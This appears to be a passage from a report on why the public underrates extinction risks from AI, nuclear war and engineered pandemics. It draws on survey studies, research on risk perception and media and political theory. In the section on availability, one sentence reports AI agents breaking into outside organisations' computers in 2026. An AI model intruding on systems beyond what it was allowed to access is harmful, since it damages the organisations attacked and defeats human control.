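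When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in an earlier survey for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, five times the tournament experts' 3%. The 15% is not a reliable measure of belief, because the most common answer was only about 1% and people give far lower figures when asked for odds rather than a probability. Still, it is evidence against the idea that most people dismiss the danger when asked about it.

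The lag is clearest for engineered pandemics. Governments spend billions on biosecurity, and most people recognise disease as a danger. But the share who thought a pandemic was a likely cause of human extinction barely changed between 2016 and 2025, while specialists became more worried that AI would help people make pathogens. Pollsters have seldom asked about engineered organisms separately, so no series of polls shows whether the public noticed.

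## Finding causes in how people judge rare disasters

A common explanation for gaps like these is that people are bad at judging disasters that are rare, enormous and unlike anything they have lived through. Psychologists have proposed several versions of this idea. A bias that affects every huge disaster might explain why all three threats get too little attention, but it can't explain why Americans in 2025 were four times as likely to pick nuclear war as AI from a list of causes of extinction. Direct evidence is also limited. ORI's *The End of the World*, which outlines a research project begun in 2025 on public views of extinction, calls the literature "scanty". Much of the rest of the evidence comes from experiments about birds, electric shocks and climate change.

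### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Parfit guessed that most people would think the step from peace to near-extinction was worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this in studies with about 2,500 people. They replaced the nuclear war in his example with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the near-extinction death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

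In the British study, 257 people in a control group ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. About 83% ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last. The researchers asked only these people whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Just 23% of them chose the last two, which the study defined as finding extinction uniquely bad.

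The researchers suspected that the others were thinking about the victims and overlooking the lost future, so they gave other groups altered versions of the question. In one version, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of people, and in another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded people to consider the long-term consequences. The "very good future" version said that, unless everyone died, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. For each group, the table gives the share of people with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

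| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. The sterilisation result is less secure, because the American increase, from 19% to 29%, narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). This uncertainty weakens the case that people overlook the future because they are thinking about deaths. The zebra result held in both countries, but people may simply care more about zebras as a species than as individuals. The same team ran all of these replications.

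The reminder also hinted strongly at an answer. Participants were asked to "please remember" the long-term consequences and then told that extinction would leave humanity with no future, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The very good future version also guaranteed that the survivors would recover, so it changed more than the quality of the future. The control version left recovery open, and someone who doubted that survivors would rebuild could reasonably think that most of the loss came with the first 80% of deaths.

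The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including a third of the Oxford control group. But the pattern remains if we count all the British participants. The shares are then 19% in the control group, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the very good future.

Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people, mostly through effective altruism channels, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. This belief may have led them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others in the movement.

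If people don't see extinction as uniquely bad, they have less reason to give special priority to threats that could kill everyone, such as loss of control over AI. But this can't explain why they pick nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, since that is a judgment about likelihood, not how bad extinction would be. It also doesn't mean they don't care about extinction. In a separate study of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and on average they rated funding work to prevent it as more important than funding other areas of government.

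### A 5% risk that isn't the top priority

People might also give extinction a low priority because they think it is very unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median of 185 Americans put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, close to the experts' 6% in the 2022 tournament. But their median threshold for making its prevention society's very highest priority was a 30% chance of extinction. For 143 Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. Two later American control groups gave thresholds of 20% and 22%.

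These answers were not very consistent. About 71% of the first American group set a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not come first. Yet 63% of the same group agreed that it should be the very highest priority, so at least a third must have given both answers. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

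Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. The researchers wanted them to notice how much larger extinction would be. The city question lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it had no clear effect on how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care. On a scale from −3, strongly favouring the other issues, to +3, strongly favouring extinction prevention, the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

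In another experiment, half of 568 Americans took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its harm, and were then told to use this method. Their thresholds and priorities hardly differed from those of the other half, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

People's priorities may be less fixed than Coleman and colleagues suggest, because the control groups in these two experiments gave very different answers. On the same scale, one averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68, a difference about 12 times as large as the one associated with the city question. The groups answered two months apart and after different questions. People may resist these particular arguments but still be strongly influenced by how a questionnaire introduces the subject.

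The low ranking may be reasonable. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths over a century is an expected loss of 400 million lives, or four million a year, about three times the number who die on the roads. So it makes sense to rank extinction above car crashes. Whether it should also rank above health care depends on what extra effort would achieve. About 92% of the first American group thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a person can believe this and still think governments know much more about improving hospitals. Some people also give more weight to those suffering now than to those who may be harmed later.

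The low ranking also doesn't seem to come from indifference to humanity's future. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people preferred a small humanity that lasted a very long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner.

The high threshold is harder to defend. A danger to eight billion people has the same expected death toll as a danger to one million if it is 8,000 times less likely. If expected deaths are what matter, someone who would make a 10% risk to the city the top priority should do the same for a risk of about 1 in 80,000 to everyone. Few people would follow that rule exactly, but a threshold of 20% or 30% for extinction ignores most of the difference in scale.

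These priorities don't explain why governments spend so little. The median American in the first study thought that 11% of world income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction. The package that Shulman and Thornley proposed would cost the United States just over 0.1% of its national income. The 11% isn't a carefully considered budget, but it doesn't suggest that the public would object to a modest programme. The same people thought the world already spent 2% of its income on this, or around $2 trillion a year. If they believe governments already spend that much, they have less reason to demand action on any of the three threats.

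### What comes easily to mind

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this habit the availability heuristic in 1973. It often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but it can fail for a disaster that has never happened. Schubert and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that the heuristic leads people to neglect new kinds of risk and rare major catastrophes. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist quotes a stronger version from the journalist Bryan Walsh, who thinks people treat such threats "as unreal" because nobody has experienced them.

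Availability, or how easily people can recall examples, could explain why they judge the threats differently, which a general failure to value the future could not. Atomic bombs have destroyed two cities, and the war in Ukraine brought nuclear threats back into the news. Britons then became much more likely to pick nuclear war as a cause of extinction. They had no comparable AI disaster to remember, which is consistent with how rarely they named AI when they weren't given a list of causes.

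COVID-19 is a problem for this explanation. It made pandemics very easy to think of, but the share of Britons who saw one as a likely cause of extinction barely rose. Perhaps a vivid example makes people expect more disasters of the same size without making them expect worse ones. That could also have limited concern about engineered pathogens.

Walsh's version also doesn't fit the finding that a quarter of Britons named asteroids and other cosmic events without being shown a list. No human has seen an asteroid wipe out a species, but many people have watched films about it. Fiction and scientific explanation can make a disaster easy to imagine even if nobody has experienced it.

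Focusing on a risk may make it seem worse. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening after focusing on it even briefly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, thinks that reminders of past disasters can help correct neglect.

Worrying more after a vivid event isn't always a bias. When AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026, the news made AI risk easier to think of, but it also gave people new evidence of what such systems might do. We can't call their reaction excessive without knowing how much the event should have changed their estimate of the risk.

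### Scope neglect and numbing

In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Groups told that the ponds killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively. This failure to respond in proportion to the size of a problem is called scope neglect. According to Kahneman, people imagine one exhausted bird soaked in oil and base their payment on how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly matters.

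The study was part of a dispute over whether courts could use such surveys to set damages after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and Exxon funded the research. Michael Hanemann, an economist who defended the surveys, pointed out that the questionnaires also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People may have reasonably concluded that the loss was minor in every case. Richard Carson, another defender, reviewed other surveys and found that in most of them, people would pay more to protect more. In some studies, payments rise with the logarithm of the problem's size, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. If concern about deaths worked that way, going from one million deaths to eight billion, 8,000 times as many, would raise concern by slightly less than four of these equal amounts.

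The bird study is therefore weak evidence that people ignore size altogether, but it is plausible that concern grows much more slowly than harm. Ord applies this milder claim to nuclear war. He argues that people treat any nuclear war as an utter disaster, and so fail to distinguish a war between countries with a few weapons from a war involving thousands. The city experiment suggests that scope neglect also affects judgements about extinction, since people lowered their thresholds once they had a smaller disaster to compare it with. But their priorities didn't clearly change, so correcting scope neglect may not be enough to change what people want governments to do.

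Scope neglect could help explain why all three threats attract too little attention compared with smaller dangers. It doesn't explain why people worry more about nuclear war than about AI, since both could kill billions.

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, described a different reaction, which he called psychic numbing. Many survivors, surrounded by the dead and dying, had stopped feeling anything. Lifton later argued that people elsewhere protected themselves from the thought of nuclear war in a similar way. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term more broadly, to describe how compassion fails to keep up with the number of victims. According to Quist, Slovic found that sympathy can begin to fade when there are two people in need instead of one.

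Slovic's idea goes further than scope neglect by implying that concern can fall as the death toll rises. The experimental support is mixed. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave more to a charity after reading about one hungry girl than after reading statistics about millions of people. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no such effect. An earlier analysis that combined many studies of identified victims had found only a small effect.

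Numbing also does not fit well with Schubert and colleagues' explanation that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims. The charity experiments may not be a good guide to how people judge extinction, because in an extinction the participants would die too.

Lifton's version of numbing might explain why public discussion of nuclear war declined in the early 1960s even as the US stockpile grew. People who had lived with the danger for years may have stopped letting themselves think about it, though they also had some reason to feel safer by then. Numbing may help explain why people say little about nuclear war between crises, but it doesn't explain poll answers well, since people today readily tell pollsters that they are afraid.

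### Fear that ignores the odds

Some research on risk suggests that people are likely to worry too much about these threats. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk provokes strong emotion, people focus on the terrible outcome and forget how unlikely it is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe the result as harmful overreaction, in which people exaggerate the benefits of precautions.

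In one experiment behind the theory, people given a vivid description of a cancer were willing to pay as much to remove a small risk of it from arsenic in drinking water as to remove a risk ten times larger. In another, people demanded similar compensation for a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as for a certain one.

Another experiment often cited for the theory did not replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When each prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when each had only a 1% chance, 70% did. This suggested that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome excites their feelings. With 20 people in each group, the difference was only seven people. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found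 a small difference in the opposite direction: 51% chose the kiss when the prizes were certain and 47% when they were unlikely. This is strong evidence against the kiss result, but it doesn't settle whether fear makes people pay less attention to probability, because Klein and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on electric shocks.

Probability neglect also fits poorly with what people say about extinction. Someone who ignored the odds would want to prevent extinction even if it were very unlikely, but most people in Coleman and colleagues' studies said it would have to be much more likely before it became the top priority. Perhaps extinction is too abstract to provoke the emotion the theory requires. In that case, the theory could still apply to a frightening news story about AI, and could explain why one threat suddenly attracts more concern than another.

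The theory is difficult to test because it says that strong emotion leads to overreaction and weak emotion leads to neglect, so a researcher can explain either result afterwards by saying that people felt more or less strongly than expected. A fair test would measure the emotion first. Polls about extinction usually ask whether people are "concerned", which could mean that they feel frightened or that they think the issue matters.

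### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic is better known for another line of research, which he summarised in a 1987 article. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of dangers on qualities such as how new and controllable they were. Most of the answers fell along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by science.

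People may fear a new threat more than an old one that is just as deadly. In the September 2026 article *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." He points out that people fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous. He thinks AI causes so much concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it.

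Polls on AI partly support the idea that people worry more about risks that are dreadful and unfamiliar. American concern that AI would end humanity fell between 2023 and late 2024, as people became more used to chatbots. But in 2025, far fewer people picked AI than nuclear weapons as a likely cause of extinction, even though AI was newer. An engineered pandemic is both dreadful and unfamiliar, so it should be especially alarming, yet there is little sign that the public gives it special attention.

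Part of the answer may be that dread matters more than unfamiliarity. In Slovic's studies, people most wanted governments to regulate the dangers they dreaded, and unfamiliarity was less closely linked to perceived risk. Nuclear war was fairly familiar but scored extremely high on dread, which fits its place at the top of the polls. A threat can also be so unfamiliar that people never think about it. People who have heard of AI but don't understand it may find it alarming, but nobody can worry about mirror bacteria without having heard of them.

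*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Arguments about AI safety may have persuaded the experts who studied them, or experts who were already worried may have been more likely to study them.

Researchers in several countries have found similar dimensions, though critics such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that they explain average ratings of different dangers much better than differences between individuals. The work also doesn't show that dread is irrational. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's research, concluded that sensible policy should follow statistical evidence instead of ordinary people's judgements. Slovic thought the public's judgements also contained some wisdom, because people care whether they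 can control a danger and whether it could kill many people at once, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. Sunstein's advice works better for air travel than for extinction, which has no accident statistics.

AI also differs from nuclear war and pandemics in having obvious everyday benefits. People tend to judge a technology they like as both safer and more useful, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2022) reports two large replications in which people who saw more risk in a technology generally saw less benefit. But telling people that the benefits were low did not make them see more risk. If the pattern extends to extinction risk, someone who enjoys using a chatbot might dismiss the danger too easily, and someone who fears losing their job to AI might be too ready to believe in it.

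### Whether one worry drives out another

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. On this theory, alarm about AI in 2026 should have made people less worried about nuclear war and pandemics, even if neither had become less dangerous.

COVID-19 was an unusually good test of the "finite pool of worry" idea because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future,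 while 33% chose COVID-19.

The share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about COVID-19, they also paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

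This seems to conflict with the experiments in which brief attention made a risk more frightening. A likely reason is that the experiments measured a momentary reaction, while the surveys measured opinions people had held for years. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI risk is a newer subject, so worry about it might fade more easily when news coverage declines.

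Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, studied a more severe crisis, the war in Ukraine. In a 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians, 56% of those who said the war had changed their lives completely were highly worried about weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex and region. But they surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether the war had increased the worry. People who are anxious by temperament may report both a greater effect of the war and more worry about the weather.

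The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also review studies in which concern about climate change fell during the economic crisis after 2008, and a Norwegian study that found a small drop during the pandemic. In another experiment, people who were not directly affected by the war supported climate policy less after reading about Russian aggression. A pool of worry may exist, but these results don't show that it is generally so small that a new fear must push out an existing one.

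*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides a closer test for AI. It examines critics' claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or saw no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. One experiment found weak evidence that people judged the impact of those harms to be smaller, but a larger one found no such effect.

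Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a few headlines, not months of news, and did not ask whether fear of AI reduces fear of nuclear war or pandemics. The YouGov polls offer some evidence on that. When British fear of nuclear war jumped in 2022, the shares of people choosing other causes of extinction hardly fell, even though people could choose no more than three. So fear of AI probably didn't make people much less afraid of war or disease in 2026, though it may have left them less time to read and talk about either.

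## Finding causes in news media, politics and institutions

Public attention to a danger depends on editors, elections and governments as well as on psychology. Even people who judged risk perfectly would hear little about a danger if reporters had nothing to cover and politicians had nothing to gain from discussing it.

### News needs something to happen

Reporters mostly cover what has changed since the last edition. If the chance of nuclear war stays at 1% a year, they have nothing new to report from one day to the next, even though the danger adds up over the years.

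In a 2007 study of about 5,000 natural disasters, the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill roughly 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. An eruption is sudden and easy to film, while a famine develops over months. Eisensee and Strömberg also found that the United States was less likely to send aid when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games don't change what victims need, so this is good evidence that coverage affects what governments do.

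Camera crews have even less to film in a catastrophe that hasn't happened than in a famine. Campaigners can partly make up for this by creating events. For example, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* announces the setting of its Doomsday Clock every January, which gives newspapers a reason to write about a danger that may have changed very little.

### The issue-attention cycle

Attention rarely lasts long once an event has attracted it. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent and then fades while still largely unsolved. Anthony Downs, an economist, divided the cycle into five stages:

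1. A serious problem exists, but few people besides those it harms pay attention.
2. A striking event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly.
3. They learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes, and others are simply bored.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional brief revivals.

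Downs expected a problem to follow this course if it harms a minority much more than the majority, arises from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and is not exciting enough to keep competing with other entertainment. Simonpoli (2023) explains these conditions in a student guide that applies the theory to racism in America.

The point about benefits fits all three threats. Many people believe that nuclear weapons protect them, research on pathogens leads to vaccines, and AI is useful at work. The point about minorities fits less well, because extinction would harm everyone. But until a catastrophe happens, there are few victims to keep campaigning after others lose interest. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have done this for nuclear weapons, but most have now died.

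Salon (2010) found that attention rose and then fell in *New York Times* stories about Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. But coverage should fall as an emergency ends, so this doesn't show that people lost interest too soon. American worry about nuclear war is better evidence, since it fell by three-quarters between 1959 and 1964 while the stockpile more than doubled. Downs's explanation would be that the cost of disarmament put people off, but they may have worried less because they had some reason to feel safer by 1964.

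Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it with records of 2,071 changes to US government organisations between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then declined, but not to its old level. In several areas where the comparison was possible, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. The general growth of the federal government may account for some of this, and a new agency doesn't mean that the problem has been solved.

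The result does support Downs's less famous claim that a problem usually keeps more attention after the cycle than it had before. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, found something similar in polls about the environment. Pollution largely disappeared from Americans' answers about the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection lasted. Counting only headlines will therefore exaggerate how much people have stopped caring.

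### Focusing events

Political scientists call the striking event in Downs's second stage a focusing event. John Kingdon, who popularised the term, argued that governments are most likely to act when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the politics are favourable. A disaster can make officials recognise the problem. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) defines a focusing event more narrowly than Kingdon, as a sudden, rare and harmful event that happens at a particular time and place and that the public learns of when officials do. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

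The setting of an event can matter as much as its size. Birkland thinks the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill had so much influence on American environmental politics partly because it polluted an Alaskan wilderness and television could show the pictures at once. The same spill in an industrial port might have seemed like more pollution in an already dirty place. Countries can also draw different lessons from the same event, as several did when the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived arguments about nuclear power.

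Birkland stresses that an event may change nothing. It gives people who already have a proposal a short time to push it, while their opponents try to slow the process until the costs become clear. He also admits that nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until they have seen its effects, so the theory is better at explaining past changes than predicting new ones.

Extinction can't be a focusing event, one that draws public attention to a problem, because nobody would be left to respond. Only smaller disasters can do that, and they may direct attention to a different problem. COVID-19 made people think about masks, vaccines and hospital beds much more than about engineered organisms. The expiry of New START in February 2026 did concern the danger of nuclear war between the largest powers, but the date had been public for five years and the expiry gave news crews little to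 film.

### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood defences and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself across elections, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results, and adjusted for national swings.

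Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated that, nationwide, a small rise in relief spending won one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Politicians seem to have understood what voters rewarded, since counties that had supported the president's party received more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending. This favouritism could make relief look more effective at winning votes than it is, although Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote.

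The table gives federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out grants to fire departments, which rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were mostly for dealing with terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
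| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The neglect of preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million:

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37 saved per dollar

Flood defences last longer than one election cycle, so the total saving was about $15 per dollar spent, after allowing for interest at 4% a year and wear at 6%. The next project might save less than this average if governments had already paid for the most urgent ones, but it could save far less and still be worth building.

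Voters didn't reward even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so slow results weren't the main reason they ignored preparedness. They also didn't reward relief spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Only payments to individuals won votes. This suggests that voters' choices reflect a response to personal benefits more than a dislike of prevention, and work to prevent extinction can't provide such payments.

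Voters may care more about prevention than the election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research which concluded that legislators fail to use public support for preparedness. This could be consistent with the election results, because people can approve of preparedness when asked and still not notice whether their own county got any. In that case, politicians could win more votes by talking about what they had prevented.

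### Safety as a public good

Safety from extinction is a global public good. No country can keep the benefit to itself, and protecting one country's people leaves no less protection for everyone else. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the world's eight billion people, shared equally. The United States, with 340 million people, would get $42.5 billion of the benefit, so it would lose money by paying for the measure alone. A country of ten million would get $1.25 billion and have even more reason to wait for another country to pay. If every government reasons this way, the measure goes unfunded, even though it is worth ten times what it costs.

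Individuals face the same problem. Someone who studies nuclear policy every weekend gives up all that free time and has almost no effect on the risk. Future generations, who have the most to lose on Parfit's view, can't vote or buy newspapers.

This argument explains less about large, rich countries. Shulman and Thornley calculated that their package of precautions would be worth its cost to the United States even if the government counted only American lives, so leaving other countries to pay would go against the national interest.

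In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett points out that public goods differ in how many countries have to contribute. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but eradicating smallpox required success everywhere. A reliable method of making AI safe would be like deflecting the asteroid, if its inventors published it. Laboratory safety is more like eradicating smallpox, because a leak from one careless laboratory could start a pandemic. Restraint in building AI is harder still, since a country that holds back may lose money and military power to one that doesn't.

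### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people can't learn from experience to handle rare, extreme risks better, because they have no such experience. Fishermen who share a fishery, by contrast, each have a reason to catch too much, but they notice when catches fall and may agree on limits before the fish run out. Wiener thinks the lack of experience with extreme risks is a better reason for taking precautions than uncertainty is.

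In a public lecture on the same idea, Wiener also described a problem he calls underdeterrence. A chemical company has reason to prevent leaks because courts can make it pay for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit deters much less if the disaster would destroy the company, its victims and the courts.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of what often happens with familiar dangers. Polls only partly support this. Before 2026, Americans rarely picked AI as a likely cause of extinction, although forecasters ranked it first. But the public considers nuclear war more likely than specialists do, and the typical American's estimate of the overall risk of extinction is close to the experts'. Wiener's idea explains weak regulation better than it explains what people believe. He also warns that precautions can create serious risks of their own,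 so a lack of experience with a catastrophe doesn't justify every proposed measure.

### Nuclear secrets and deterrence specialists

Secrecy adds to these problems for nuclear weapons. US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and governments have often concealed accidents and false alarms. Petrov's decision in 1983 didn't become public until the 1990s, and few people had heard of Arkhipov's part in the Cuban missile crisis before 2002. Either incident might have become a focusing event if the public had learned of it within days.

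Specialists also discuss the subject in language that outsiders find hard to follow. The American scholar Carol Cohn, who spent a year among nuclear strategists in the 1980s, wrote in a 1987 article that they had no word for peace and that the closest term was "strategic stability". As she became more fluent, she found it harder to express her objections.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks many specialists censor themselves by taking the continued existence of nuclear weapons for granted. In a 2022 article, he and Kjølv Egeland reported that leading foreign-policy think tanks commonly take money from governments or companies with an interest in the weapons, and that people in the field said this funding affected what analysts felt free to say. Funding from supporters of disarmament could similarly influence analysts in the other direction, but there is much less of it.

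Pelopidas also argues that decades without nuclear use have made officials overconfident. If officials avoided war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis partly through luck, the outcome is weak evidence that they had the crisis under control. He is partly right, but some of that confidence is justified, because decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a very high yearly risk. They don't rule out a lower yearly risk that would add up to a serious one over a century.

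Secrecy and gatekeeping don't explain why attention to nuclear war rose and fell, because governments were also secretive in the late 1950s and early 1980s, when it was a leading public concern. Specialists' influence probably matters more between crises, when few other people follow the subject.

Wright (2022), in *What's so funny about nuclear war?*, says the nuclear threat largely vanished from public consciousness after the Cold War and has returned only briefly since. In July 2022 New York City published a short video about what to do after a nuclear attack, and many people responded with confusion and ridicule. The video's cheerful closing line, "You've got this!", invited some of this reaction, but other politicians could still reasonably conclude that it was safer not to mention the subject.

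### Biological risks after COVID-19

A biologist who describes a dangerous pathogen in detail might help somebody make it. In 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board supported publication of revised papers the following year. People who want to warn the public without helping an attacker have to be vague, which makes their warnings hard for reporters to check.

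Scientists sometimes discuss a danger openly instead of staying silent. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 published their reasoning at length. They thought the ability to make such organisms was probably at least a decade away, which made publishing safer.

Governments have also hidden biological accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president didn't acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

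COVID-19 got more attention than any accident or warning, but interest in the disease declined. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who called it a major threat to public health fell from 67% in July 2020 to 21% in late 2024. Much of the fall was reasonable, because vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease less deadly, but that immunity would not protect people from a different pathogen. Downs's third stage may help explain why interest in preventing the next pandemic is also hard to sustain. People had learned that fighting a pandemic involves sacrifices, including closed schools and lost work, and politicians had little to gain by returning to the subject.

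### AI companies and the people who report on them

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who are building it. Critics suspect that these warnings are partly advertising, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. They also suspect that strict rules would hurt small competitors more than large companies. But companies also have a strong interest in seeming safe, because fear may drive customers away and lead governments to intervene. Commercial interest could lead a company either to warn or to reassure, so it doesn't by itself predict how much attention the danger will get. Because of these interests, outsiders should check a company's claims and give more weight to statements that could cost it money.

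Reporters covering AI often depend on the companies developing it for information. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied British news about AI in 2018. Nearly 60% of articles focused on the industry's products, announcements or research, and a third of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and reporters have since had many more critics and incidents to write about. But outsiders still can't examine an unreleased system unless its developer allows them to.

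Staff at AI companies have sometimes had good reason to keep quiet too. Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, risked losing valuable shares in the company if they refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it. Some news publishers also have financial ties to AI companies, which pay to use their articles, although *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for using its work without permission.

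Reporters' dependence on the companies probably affects which dangers people hear about more than it affects the number of stories. Reporters can write often about a threat to humanity and still rely on the companies' own tests to describe it.

### Neglect or delegation

Governments spend heavily on defence and biodefence with little public debate. Citizens may have sensibly delegated these subjects, just as they rarely discuss bridge inspections because they expect engineers to handle them. Mueller (1996) argues that the American public pays very little attention to international affairs of any kind, so its silence about nuclear war may have nothing to do with the prospect of extinction.

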